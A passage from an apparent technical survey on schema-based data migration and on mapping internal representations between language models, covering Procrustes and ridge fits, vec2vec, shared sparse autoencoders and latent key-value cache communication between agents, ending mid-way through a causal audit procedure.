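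Merging can also make values contradict each other. As we saw, sending landlines to mobiles is not a functor, but sending mobiles to landlines is, because the mobile schema has no equation to preserve. Suppose a mobile with a Boston area code is in Chicago. The landline equation requires the two regions to be the same, so Σ merges Boston and Chicago into one row, for this phone and all the others. In the plain model, this merger produces no error. If the regions' names are attributes, the result implies that the text "Boston" equals the text "Chicago". Schultz and Wisnesky point out that databases in their system can be inconsistent in this way, so someone has to check for it.

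### The same problem in relational data exchange

Database researchers had already developed a theory of such migrations without category theory. Ronald Fagin and colleagues set out this theory, called relational data exchange, in 2005. It uses rules to connect the rows of a source database to those of a target. One rule might be that if x is a courier with vehicle v, then x is a person with vehicle v and some address. Every target database that satisfies the rules is a solution. There are usually many solutions, since a solution may include extra people and may fill in an unknown address with any value.

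A procedure called the chase starts from the source data and adds the rows that the rules require, using placeholders for unknown values. If it finishes, the result is a universal solution, meaning that it has a homomorphism to every other solution, so it contains nothing beyond what the source and the rules imply. *Fast Left Kan Extensions Using The Chase* (2022) uses the similarity between the chase and Σ to compute Σ faster on large databases. According to *Informal Data Transformation Considered Harmful*, relational theory has only this one operation for each schema mapping, with no separate counterparts of Δ and Π.

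Relational theory treats two rows with the same values as one row, while Σ gives every row its own identifier. If the tables contain only names, and an Ana appears in both, the relational result has 6 persons and the Σ result has 7. We can't tell from either result whether the two Anas are the same woman.

B can rely on such a result for certain answers, which are answers to a query that hold in every solution. Suppose the courier Ana has a van and the customer Ana lives at 3 Mill Street. The universal solution has one row for Ana with the van and an unknown address, and another with the address and an unknown vehicle. It is certain that an Ana has a van and that an Ana lives at 3 Mill Street, but not that the Ana with the van lives there, because that holds in only some solutions.

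For queries that only select, combine and list rows, B can find the certain answers by running the query on the universal solution and discarding any answer that contains a placeholder. This method does not work for counting. If the two Anas have separate rows, the universal solution contains seven people, but another solution merges the Anas, and a third includes people A has no record of. Seven is therefore the correct number of rows, but may not be the number of people.

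Data exchange also has a test for whether a mapping can be inverted. If two different source databases have the same solutions, the target can't show which one it came from, so no inverse exists. The courier mapping fails this test when the tables contain only names, because "Ana is a courier" and "Ana is a customer" both require only that Ana be a person. The best reverse rule is that every person is a courier or a customer, and even this holds only if all of B's persons came from A. Δ instead makes every person both a courier and a customer.

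Attributes can make an inverse possible. If couriers have vehicles and customers have addresses, then after the chase, a person with a known vehicle must have been a courier, and one with a known address must have been a customer. These two reverse rules recover A's tables exactly, but only until B replaces the placeholders with values. If B fills in the make of a customer's car, the first rule will list her as a courier.

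### One building in three vocabularies

The Categorical Query Language (CQL) is open-source software that carries out these migrations. According to *Categorical Data Integration for Computational Science* (2019), CQL can check that a transformation respects the constraints on the data before running it, and it records where each result came from. The checks have limits because, as Schultz and colleagues note, no algorithm can decide for every schema whether two paths are equal.

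In *A Categorical Approach to Semantic Interoperability Across Building Lifecycle*, Nagy, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) used CQL to connect three data standards for buildings. Architects use IFC for design data, operators use BRICK for equipment and sensors, and property managers use RealEstateCore for leases. The researchers used simplified versions of all three and data on five rooms.

They declared by hand that an IFC "space", a BRICK "location" and a RealEstateCore "room" are the same table, and that an IFC "distribution element" is the same as a piece of BRICK "equipment". The software then built a combined schema and used Σ to move each database into it. It applied further rules with the chase and used Δ to return the enriched data to each standard.

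In the first test, the BRICK database started empty. One rule copied each sensor's device number from the IFC data, and a query then returned the right room name, floor area and device number for all five air conditioners. An earlier study got the same result by matching device numbers by hand. The second test combined all three standards to produce energy bills, using tenants and rents from RealEstateCore, meter readings from BRICK and floor areas from IFC. It also set the thermostats to 26°C in vacant rooms and 22°C in occupied ones. Nobody wrote a direct mapping between BRICK and RealEstateCore, because the link followed from the other two mappings.

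Nagy and colleagues call the method "correct-by-construction", meaning that the result is guaranteed to satisfy the formulas that specify it. But those formulas can be wrong for a different building. In their simplified BRICK schema, two path equations make rooms and pieces of equipment correspond one-to-one. If a room had two air conditioners, Σ would merge them into one, and if it had none, Σ would create one. The thermostat rules work for the five rooms in the example because each has its own heating and cooling zone. If a vacant and an occupied room shared a zone, the rules would require its thermostat to be at both 26°C and 22°C. The published code for the three-way test sets the option "require_consistency" to false, so users may not get an error message.

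The rule for matching rooms is also fragile. It merges any two locations with the same name, which works for five rooms but not for two buildings that each have a Room 240. The researchers say they have also tried approximate matching, to allow for small differences in naming. On this data, a rule that tolerated a one-character difference would merge Room 240 with Room 440.

The study also lists an automated round trip among the method's features. The software sends each source's data through the combined schema and back, then measures how much information each table gained or lost. This would be a practical use of the unit, and it could have exposed several of these problems, but the paper says it does not describe the feature and reports no measurements. It does show that the approach works on a small example with correspondences that experts chose. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that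 users still need to know first-order logic, and that the method still has to be tested for speed and on realistic building models.

### What the theory takes as given

All of these guarantees depend on F, which people or matchers have to supply. In an earlier project, described in *Functorial Data Migration*, Wisnesky, Spivak and colleagues (2015) added facts about materials to a database of manufacturing equipment, so that a search for machines that can drill iron would also return machines that can drill metal. The facts came from an ontology with its own vocabulary. The researchers went through it by hand to extract the hierarchy of materials and a list of synonyms between the two vocabularies. The rest ran automatically, and a test query that had returned two rows then returned many more.

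More rows are an improvement only if the synonyms are right. In the researchers' example, the ontology might use "ferrous" where the database has "iron". If the ontology also classifies steel as ferrous, treating the two words as synonyms makes steel a kind of iron. A search for machines that can drill steel would then return a machine that can drill only soft iron, even though every step of the calculation was correct.

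Two functors between the same schemas can even give opposite results. The textbook *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018) starts with a table that lists each state of a simple machine and the state that follows it. Using Δ with one functor turns the table into a graph with an arrow from each state to the next. A second functor swaps the start and end of every arrow. It satisfies the same theorems, but its graph shows the machine running backward. The textbook chooses the first functor simply because it makes sense to its authors.

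In *Ologs*, Spivak and Kent (2011) try to make such choices open to inspection. An olog ("ontology log") is a category in which every object and arrow has a plain English label stating its intended meaning. The labels record one author's view of the world. In their example, an olog assigns a man and a woman to each marriage, and a reader who recognises marriages between two men will think it wrong. Spivak and Kent regard this as a difference between world-views, not a defect in the olog. They expect that one person's olog will rarely fit inside another's, and suggest that the two people agree on a smaller common olog with a mapping into each of theirs.

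They also define when a mapping is meaningful, which is a stricter condition than being a functor. If A intends something as an instance of one of its types, the author of B's olog must accept it as an instance of the corresponding type in B's olog. Given actual data, the test is whether there is a homomorphism from A's data I to Δ(J), where J is B's data.

In the version of B's schema with separate tables for couriers and customers, F could send A's couriers to B's customers and A's customers to B's couriers, like the earlier swap of "approve" and "reject". This F is fully faithful, so the round trip returns A's data intact. Spivak and Kent's test on actual data also passes if the tables contain only row identifiers and neither of B's tables is empty, because any row can then go to any other. If names are added as attributes, each of A's couriers must go to a customer in B's data with the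 same name. If both agents have records of the same people, the test then fails for any courier who has never ordered anything.

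## Fitting a map between the internal representations of two models

A concept inside a neural network is a pattern of activations, without the name that a table or class has. Two networks with similar accuracy can have different patterns for the same input, as Mutlu's digit classifiers did. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) argues that the architecture and random starting weights determine the coordinates, while the data and task determine which things lie close together. If that is right, a translator mostly has to find a change of coordinates.

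The identifiability theorems described earlier guarantee a linear change of coordinates only under strict conditions. In practice, researchers fit a map and test it on new inputs.

### Paired texts and a linear fit

The simplest method runs both models on the same texts, so that each text yields a pair of vectors. Let the rows of a matrix X be the first model's vectors and the rows of Y the second model's, in the same order. We want a matrix W that brings XW close to Y. Ridge regression chooses the W that minimises

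‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ sets a small penalty on large weights. The solution is W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

The Procrustes problem is stricter. It allows only rotations and reflections, which leave every length and angle unchanged. Its solution uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and a second rotation or reflection:

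XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, so the best W is UVᵀ.

In other words, we keep the two rotations and throw away the stretch Σ.

Suppose three models each describe insurance claims with two numbers.

| Claim | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Expensive | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) |

For the map from A to B, XᵀY has rows (0, 4) and (−1, 0). U is the identity, Σ contains the stretches 4 and 1, and W has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). W is therefore a quarter turn anticlockwise, and it takes both claims exactly to their positions in B.

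From A to C, the rows of XᵀY are (0, 4) and (−3, 0). Only the stretch has changed, so Procrustes returns the same quarter turn and puts the expensive claim at (−1, 0) instead of (−3, 0). An unpenalised linear fit maps both claims correctly, but this proves little because, with two pairs in two dimensions, a linear map can match any two targets exactly, even random ones. A fitted map needs to be tested on texts that were not used to fit it.

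Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, ran such a test on 20 pairs of language models from different families and of different sizes. They fitted maps between the activations at the end of each question, using 70% of the questions. The table gives the average R² on the other 30%, for layers three quarters of the way through both models. R² is the share of the variance that a map explains. It is zero for a map that always predicts the average and negative for one that does worse.

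| Map | Factual questions | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.343 | 0.256 |
| Rotation only | −0.557 | −1.290 |
| Ridge regression on shuffled pairs | −0.274 | −0.218 |

The models therefore share some linear structure, but a pure rotation does not capture it. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to scaling and a shift in averages, which ridge regression can correct.

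The maps also failed outside the subject they were fitted on. A map fitted on factual questions had an average R² of −3.83 on arithmetic, and the reverse gave −1.73. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of reasoning occupy separate parts of the activation space. The small sample could also explain the failure. About 570 factual questions are very few for fitting a map between vectors with thousands of components, and they may not have covered the directions that arithmetic uses. In either case, an agent that applied the factual map to arithmetic would get no error message, because the output vector would still have the right length.

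### Coordinates relative to shared anchors

Instead of fitting a map, both models can describe each text by its similarity to a fixed list of shared examples, called anchors. If E(x) is a model's vector for text x and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, the relative representation of x is

r(x) = [cos(E(x), E(a₁)), …, cos(E(x), E(aₖ))]

where cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Each model computes this list from its own vectors, so the two lists have the same length even if the models' vectors do not. Maiorca developed the method with Luca Moschella and others, and reports that it can even align brain scans of different people who saw the same images.

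The urgent and expensive claims can serve as anchors. A claim that A puts at (1, 1) has a similarity of 0.71 to each anchor. B puts it at (−1, 1), where both similarities are again 0.71, so A and B agree without a fitted map. C puts the same claim at (−3, 1), where its similarity is 0.32 to the urgent anchor and 0.95 to the expensive one. Rotation and uniform scaling don't change relative coordinates, but a stretch along one axis distorts them, and Procrustes can't correct for such a stretch either. A reader of C's relative coordinates would mistake an ordinary mixed claim for a mainly expensive one.

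### Translating without paired data

Anchors and linear fits need some texts that both models have processed. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that translation can work without any. They study text embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole passages, mainly for search. Their method, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from each of two embedding models, computed from different passages. It trains adapters that carry both sets of vectors into a shared space and out again, under four demands:

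- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- A vector that goes to the other model and back should also return unchanged.
- A second network, trained to spot translations, should fail to tell them from the other model's real vectors. The same applies inside the shared space.
- Two passages should be about as similar after translation as before.

The second demand is a round trip, which we have seen is a weak check. When Jha and colleagues removed the fourth demand and kept the other three, the share of passages for which the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates fell from 91% to zero. But training is easily disrupted. Removing any of the other parts they tested, or leaving the settings untuned, had the same effect, so the result does not show that the fourth demand matters more than the rest.

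With all four in place, the correct vector came first for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the pair of models. The method is also a security risk, because someone who steals a database of vectors can translate them into a known model's space and then partly reconstruct the texts. For some pairs of models, this revealed information about up to 80% of a sample of company emails.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, gets similar results with linear algebra:

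1. Subtract the average vector from each set and scale all vectors to length one.
2. Sort each set into 20 clusters and measure how similar the cluster centres are to each other.
3. Match the two sets of centres so that their patterns of similarity agree as well as possible. Repeat the clustering and matching 30 times, because single attempts are unreliable.
4. Use the matched centres as anchors. For each vector in the first set, find the 50 in the second with the most similar relative coordinates, and treat their average as its partner.
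5. Solve the Procrustes problem for these makeshift pairs, then find better partners with the resulting map and repeat.

This takes under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor. The correct vector ranked first at least 96% of the time for every pair of models. A rotation works much better here than it did for Armstrong and colleagues. Two likely reasons are that Dar removes the average vectors first and that developers train embedding models to make the angles between vectors reflect meaning.

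Both methods assume that the two sets of texts cover the same mix of subjects. If one insurer mostly handles cars and the other mostly houses, the clusters may not correspond. Both methods also need clusters that differ in how common they are or how similar they are to other clusters. If "approve" and "reject" were equally common and equally similar to everything else, swapping them would still satisfy all of vec2vec's constraints and leave Dar's matching score unchanged. A few texts with known partners would show which match is correct, so it is worth obtaining some even when the method doesn't require them.

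The usual measure of quality, the average cosine similarity between a translated vector and the correct one, can make a translation look better or worse than it is. The next table shows translations from GTR to E5, two common embedding models. The medical records test vec2vec on a subject far from its training texts.

| Method and texts | Average cosine similarity | Correct vector closest |
|---|---|---|
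| vec2vec, encyclopedia passages | 0.83 | 84% |
| vec2vec, medical records | 0.82 | 1% |
| mini-vec2vec, encyclopedia passages | 0.49 | 98% |

On medical records, the similarity barely changed, but the translated vectors were almost useless for telling one patient's record from another's. A baseline little better than random also scored 0.83 on the encyclopedia passages. Dar notes that the average vector makes up roughly 30% to 70% of every vector's length. Any two vectors from the same model can therefore look alike, and a translator can score well by producing vectors close to the average. Dar's cosine scores are lower partly because they exclude this shared component.

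### Do models converge on one representation?

Jha and colleagues take their results as support for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The original version, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one learns from text and another from images. If the hypothesis were fully true, translators would become easier to build as models improved.

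Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. For each picture, they listed its ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model, then counted how many the two lists had in common. The overlap was greater for stronger language models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with more pictures to choose from. The average overlap fell from 0.135 (about 1.4 neighbours in ten) with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 (less than one shared neighbour for every 12 pictures) with 15 million. For a picture of a car, a small collection may contain only one other car, so both models pick it. A large collection has closer matches, so the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle while the language model picks one of the same make. The overlap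 between two vision models, or between two language models, was far more stable as the collection grew.

The overlap did hold up when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion to the collection, to 1% of its size. So vision and language models form similar broad categories but order the items within them differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests missing information is not the whole problem. The original trend also did not continue for recent language models when Koepke and colleagues measured capability with reasoning tests, although it partly did on the older tests Huh and colleagues had used.

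In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that many similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions even when two representations are unrelated. Taking the best score over all pairs of layers also favours deeper models, because they have more pairs and so more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both, they shuffle the pairing of the inputs many times and measure the score that chance alone produces. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappears, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remains. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is still a coarse measure.

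*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defends a broader form of convergence. For each model, the paper links all the inputs into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then compares which links two models share. The shared links span the whole collection, and they too increase with model capacity after the same correction. When the lengths of the links must also match, the agreement weakens and the trend flattens.

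A good translation can exist between two models even when few of their nearest neighbours match. If a routine claim is at (0, 0) in all three toy models, its nearest neighbour in A is the expensive claim, at a distance of 1. In C, the expensive claim is at a distance of 3 and the urgent one is nearer. The nearest neighbours differ, yet a linear map carries one model exactly onto the other.

Conversely, two models can have the same geometry and still be unable to use each other's vectors. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou et al., 2026) calls shared neighbourhoods "similarity" and shared coordinates "alignment". A and B are perfectly similar, but a rule that calls a claim urgent when its first number exceeds 1 works in A and fails in B, where the urgent claim is at (0, 2).

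Doshi and colleagues study the difference with artificial languages that share their deeper grammatical rules but not their vocabulary or surface rules. A network has to learn the deeper structure before it can predict the next word, so the representations of a sentence and its translation are most alike in the middle layers. This was also true of two networks that had each learned only one of the languages. But even a single network represented the two languages in shared coordinates only when its training data contained enough sentences that mixed them. Separately trained agents never have that common training signal, so we should expect to need a fitted map even if the hypothesis is broadly right.

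The evidence gives good reason to try fitting a map between the internal representations of two language models. If one agent works from images and the other from text, a translator may reliably translate "car" but still lose the distinctions between one car and another.

### One adapter pair per model

Fitting a separate map for each ordered pair of models becomes impractical as the number of models grows, since 15 models need 210 maps. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead connect each model once to a shared space, which they call the Universal Activation Bus. An encoder Eₘ maps model m's activations into the space and a decoder Dₘ maps from the space back to model m's activations, so the translation of an activation h from m to n is Dₙ(Eₘ(h)).

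Each encoder has a linear adapter of its own, followed by a small network that all models share, and the decoder has the same design in reverse. Kim and colleagues trained the system on 1.4 million matched positions in web text, instructions, code and mathematics. Models split text into tokens differently, so they used only positions where a token ends in all four of the training models. The training rewards three things:

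- A model's activation should survive a trip into the shared space and back.
- It should also decode into the activation that another model has for the same text.
- In the shared space, versions of the same text should lie closer together than versions of different texts.

After training, Kim and colleagues freeze the shared parts. To add a new model, they fit only its own two adapters so that its vectors land near the average of the existing models' vectors, which means the existing translations cannot change. About 10,000 matched positions were enough to connect OLMo-2-7B, which was not used in the original training.

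The main test is to use a text's vector from one model to find the same text among 3,600 vectors from another. On new documents of the same kinds as the training data, the right text came first at least 99.6% of the time. On unfamiliar texts, such as harmful requests, film reviews and toxic comments, it came first only 61% to 79% of the time. Many of these texts resemble each other, so the right one often narrowly missed first place, and it was among the first ten in 80% to 91% of cases.

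These figures cover only models that had passed a screening test. Kim and colleagues fitted a ridge regression between each of nine candidates and Llama-3.2-3B, then used it to look for the right text among 4,096. Four candidates passed, scoring at least 90%. The other five, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5-mini, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B, failed, scoring at most 5%.

The sharp divide is useful because it makes failures easy to spot before anyone relies on a translation. It does not show that the rejected models have different concepts. Armstrong and colleagues found some linear structure shared with other versions of Gemma, Mistral and Phi, and a smaller Gemma 3 model works in the shared dictionary described below. The failures may be due more to the chosen layer or the scaling of the activations.

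### What near-perfect retrieval leaves out

The four models that passed the screen scored between 98.6% and 99.6%, but the fitted maps explained only 35% to 44% of the variance in the activations. These results are compatible because picking one text out of 4,096 takes 12 bits of information. An activation has thousands of components, so a map can lose most of the information in them and still pass.

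The finished Bus has the same blind spot. Its shared space has 3,072 dimensions, fewer than OLMo's 4,096, and mapping OLMo's activations into it and back preserves only 73% of their variance. For Qwen3-14B, which Kim and colleagues connected later, it preserves 59%. Both models still retrieve the right text more than 99% of the time. Nobody knows in advance whether the 41% lost for Qwen3-14B is noise or contains a distinction that some task needs.

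We can look for such losses one concept at a time. Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers in the shared space to detect nine properties of a text, using only the four original models, then applied them to OLMo. The average score fell only slightly, from 0.966 to 0.959, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the classifier for whether a question that invites a stereotype can be answered from its text scored 0.853 on OLMo, compared with at least 0.956 on each of the other four models.

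They found a much larger loss when they reused a program that describes activations in words. Its developers had built it for Qwen2.5-7B, so Kim and colleagues translated other models' activations into that model's space first. A separate classifier then had to work out from the description which of the nine groups of test texts the original belonged to. For OLMo, it was right 84.9% of the time, which looks like a modest drop from 95.3% for Qwen2.5-7B itself. Nearly all the damage was in one group:

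| Group of texts | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo, after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (film reviews) | 100% | 6% |
| The other eight groups | 86% to 100% | 86% to 100% |

The simple sentiment classifier worked well on OLMo in the shared space, so the information was still present there. It was lost later, either in the decoding into Qwen2.5-7B's space or in the step that produces the description. A user would still have received fluent descriptions.

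### A shared dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder is meant to identify individual concepts, which none of the maps so far does. It learns a long list, or dictionary, of features and rebuilds each activation by combining the few that apply, in varying amounts. One feature might respond to numbers and another to nationalities. Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for every model, so they have to describe the features again each time.

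In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number is meant to represent the same concept in all four. Training combines the four encoders' scores to select which features apply to a piece of text, and scales the scores so that a model with large activations does not dominate. Half the time, though, only one model's encoder, picked at random, selects the features, because people will use the system that way later. Each decoder then learns to rebuild its own model's activation from the selected features, and also from the amounts that the other models assign to them.

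The shared dictionary explains 80.3% of the variance in a model's activations on average when it uses only that model's features. Dedicated dictionaries explain 83.1%, so sharing keeps 96.6% of their performance. Rebuilding one model's activations from another's features explains less, at 74.9%. Even that figure overstates how well a translation would work, because the test used the receiving model's vote to help select features and its activations to scale the result. In a real exchange, the sender would have neither. Ognev and colleagues say that replacing the exact scale with a learned one lowers the result by a few points.

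The models also select different features when run separately. Each selects 128 for a given piece of text, and on average 59 of these are common to all four models. Matching feature 500 in A to feature 500 in B is therefore more like proposing a strong candidate for a translation than defining one.

The evidence for shared meaning covers only some of the features. Ognev and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature and tested how clearly the description predicted when the feature would respond. Only 17% of the features had a description that was clear for at least one of the four models. Those descriptions worked well across all four models, with an average clarity of 0.85 out of 1. The other features may well have shared meanings too, but nobody has yet put them into words. Two models may also use a feature differently even if it responds to the same texts in both,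 and Ognev and colleagues found only partial agreement in how the models used the features.

Rare concepts are the easiest to lose unnoticed. Suppose that "suspected fraud" accounts for one token in a thousand and the same share of the variance. If the dictionary dropped everything about it, the explained variance would fall from 80.3% to about 80.2%. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their averages give rare tokens little weight. A developer who cares about fraud should test the dictionary on fraud cases and ignore the average.

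### Features that differ between training runs

A new model can join the frozen dictionary much as it would join the Bus, but the existing descriptions stay valid only as long as nobody retrains the dictionary. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for the same model on different amounts of data and paired up their features as well as possible. For one type of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features in the version trained on 5 million tokens closely matched a feature in the version trained on 500 million. The share was 29% for the version trained on 50 million tokens, even though it preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the 500-million-token version.

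Random starting weights have a similar effect. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which dictionaries trained on the same data from different starting points learned substantially different features. More reassuringly, other work they cite found that the unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction and tend to lie in the same few directions each time, divided up differently. In the toy example, one run might learn "urgent" and "expensive", and another "urgent and expensive" and "urgent but cheap". Both pairs describe every claim equally well, but a translator that assumed the features matched one to one would get many claims wrong.

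Ognev and colleagues report that three training runs of their shared dictionary agreed to within 0.003 in the share of variance explained. Dictionaries can match this closely on that measure and still contain different features, so feature 500 may not mean the same thing in all three. Anyone who stores correspondences by feature number also has to store which trained dictionary the numbers refer to.

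## Checking that the receiver uses what was sent

A map can fit well and still fail when one agent uses it to send its internal states to another. Suppose a claims agent sends a payment agent its activations for claim 17, which it suspects of fraud. Someone who says that the message got through could mean three things:

- The information is in the message. Suspicious claims produce different vectors from honest ones.
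- Someone can decode it. A trained classifier can tell the two kinds of vector apart.
- The receiver acts on it. The payment agent withholds payment because of the message, and would otherwise have paid.

Each claim is stronger than the one before, and we have already seen each of the first two hold without the next. An encrypted latent holds information that is impractical to extract. The descriptions produced through the Universal Activation Bus missed the sentiment of OLMo's film reviews, although a classifier could still decode it. A classifier learns from labelled examples that the receiver never sees, so its success does not show that the receiver can decode the information too. To test the third claim, we have to change the message and see whether the receiver's behaviour changes.

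### How models send latent messages

A latent message consists of activations or cached internal states that one model sends to another in place of text. One method puts the sender's hidden states, the activations passed from layer to layer, in front of the receiver's prompt as if they were words. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the final-layer states of the last 64 tokens of a message. In Qwen3-4B these vectors are about 140 times as long as the vectors for ordinary input tokens, so the method rotates them, shortens them and moves each partway towards the vector of the nearest real token. It scored best or tied for best in 22 of 26 combinations of model and task. But all the agents in a run were copies of one model, so the result does not show that the method works between differently trained agents.

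Most recent methods send the key-value cache instead. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token and stores both. When the model generates the next token, each layer computes a query vector q and compares it with the stored keys. Token i, with key kᵢ, gets a weight proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where d is the number of entries in each key. The layer then averages the values using these weights.

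A receiver that gets another model's keys may attend to the wrong token. In the toy models used earlier, A puts the urgent claim at (2, 0) and the expensive one at (0, 1), while B puts them at (0, 2) and (−1, 0). Suppose these vectors are keys and B's query for urgent claims is (0, 2). With its own keys, B gives the urgent claim 94% of the attention weight. With A's keys, it gives the expensive claim 80%. The calculation still runs without an error, and there is no text for a person to check.

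Copies of one model avoid this problem because they share coordinates, so LatentMAS can place the sender's cache in front of the receiver's. For different models, Cache-to-Cache (C2C) trains a small network, called a projector, to convert the sender's cache and merge it into the receiver's.

### Cache transfer between different models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, connected Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters in all six sender-receiver pairings, using an adapter that converts the sender's cache for the receiver. Keys depend on a token's position, so the adapter removes the sender's position code and later adds the receiver's. It pairs layers at similar relative depths, so layer 20 of a 40-layer receiver gets its cache from layer 18 of a 36-layer sender. The adapter first learns to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed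 from the same text, then to produce caches that lead the receiver to correct answers.

In the hardest test, only the sender saw the question. Receivers given the sender's cache solved 82% to 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, compared with 19% to 57% when the sender wrote a text message instead. These answers are hard to guess, so the receivers must have used what was in the cache. The method also worked from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B, but less generally. With the question hidden from the receiver, the cache beat text on three benchmarks similar to the training data and did worse than text on three others.

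High accuracy is much weaker evidence that the receiver uses the cache when the receiver can also read the question. In a separate experiment with two copies of Qwen3-4B, Chen and colleagues set most of the cache to zero. A receiver given the question reached 88.3% on GSM8K with only 10 of the 288 groups of keys and values, compared with 91.7% with all of them. Without the question, its accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups.

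In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents part of the evidence for a question. They tested every pairing of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model, six with different models and three with identical ones. Their translator, XKV, scored an average of 52.4 across five tasks, compared with 48.9 for text messages, and was 6.8 times as fast.

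It is less clear how much of this came from the senders. On HotpotQA, where an answer combines facts from two documents, Llama scored 55.0 with messages from Qwen, 55.1 with messages from Gemma and 55.7 with messages from another Llama. With text messages from the same senders, it scored 44.0, 44.5 and 52.0. All three senders may have encoded their documents equally well, or training the translator may have mostly taught Llama how to answer this kind of question, whatever the message contained. Giving Llama messages about the wrong question would help distinguish these explanations.

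### When a good fit is not enough

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. The models have different weights but split text into the same tokens. The map had an R² of 0.883 on vectors scaled to a standard length. They then inserted the translated states into one layer of the receiver while it answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

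| What the receiver got | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No message | 8.8% |
| A text message from the sender | 8.3% |
| Translated states, added weakly to its own | 9.3% |
| Translated states in place of its own | 0.25% |
| The same, rescaled to the usual length | 0.76% |
| Translated states from the wrong question | 0.59% |
| Its own states, taken out and put back | 8.8% |

The last row shows that the insertion itself did no damage. The translated vectors were far too short, averaging 0.85 in length compared with 68.7 for the receiver's own states, but correcting this hardly helped. Adding the states weakly made no detectable difference (the 95% interval for the change was −0.4 to +1.3 points). This lack of improvement is weak evidence against latent messages, because even a text message did not help such a small receiver. The harm from replacing the receiver's states is much clearer.

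R² can stay high despite this kind of failure because it weights each direction by its variance, whether or not the receiver relies on that direction. For the same reason, it hardly drops when a rare concept is lost. A map with an R² of 0.88 could still lose the one component that the payment agent uses to decide whether to pay.

Other models can work together with a much lower R². *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) joined the first layers of one model to the remaining layers of another, using a version of Pythia and RWKV-4-Raven-7B, which differ in architecture and weights. The adapter's R² was only 0.56 in one direction and 0.59 in the other. The joined models could still answer science questions, though none did as well as Pythia alone.

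Kotama and colleagues also replaced the adapter with a linear map. In a separate comparison of fit, such maps had an R² only 0.07 lower than the adapter's from RWKV to Pythia and 0.04 lower in the other direction. Accuracy fell by 8 to 23 points when RWKV came first, but rose or fell by no more than 3.4 points when Pythia did. A small difference in fit can therefore affect accuracy a lot or very little, depending on which model uses the result.

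In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tested three pairs of differently trained models to see whether translated states matched the receiver's own states and whether the receiver used them. In the matching test, a learned map had to find the receiver's state for the right question among 20. It succeeded 45% to 50% of the time in every pair, against 5% by chance. To test use, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the translated state while the receiver was writing and checked whether the resulting text was closest to the right question.

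| Sender and receiver | State from the right question | State from the wrong question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Only the first pair showed an effect, with a 95% interval of 10% to 40% for the success rate. The 30 trials were three runs of each of ten questions, so the evidence is probably weaker than that interval suggests. Even the successful outputs matched the questions only loosely. After receiving the state for a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle, Phi-3-mini wrote about the number of legs on animals, so the state had conveyed something about the topic but not the question itself.

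### The causal audit

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, set out a procedure for finding out what a message contributes. They keep the receiver's weights, prompt and settings fixed and change only the message:

1. Run the receiver with no message and record its accuracy, U₀.
2. Give it a message of similar length that the same sender produced for another question. Repeat with four such messages and average the results to get U_other.
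3. Give it a message that it produced itself from the current question, with the same amount of computation. This gives U_self.
4. Give it the real message, which gives U_real.

The total effect of the message then splits into two parts:

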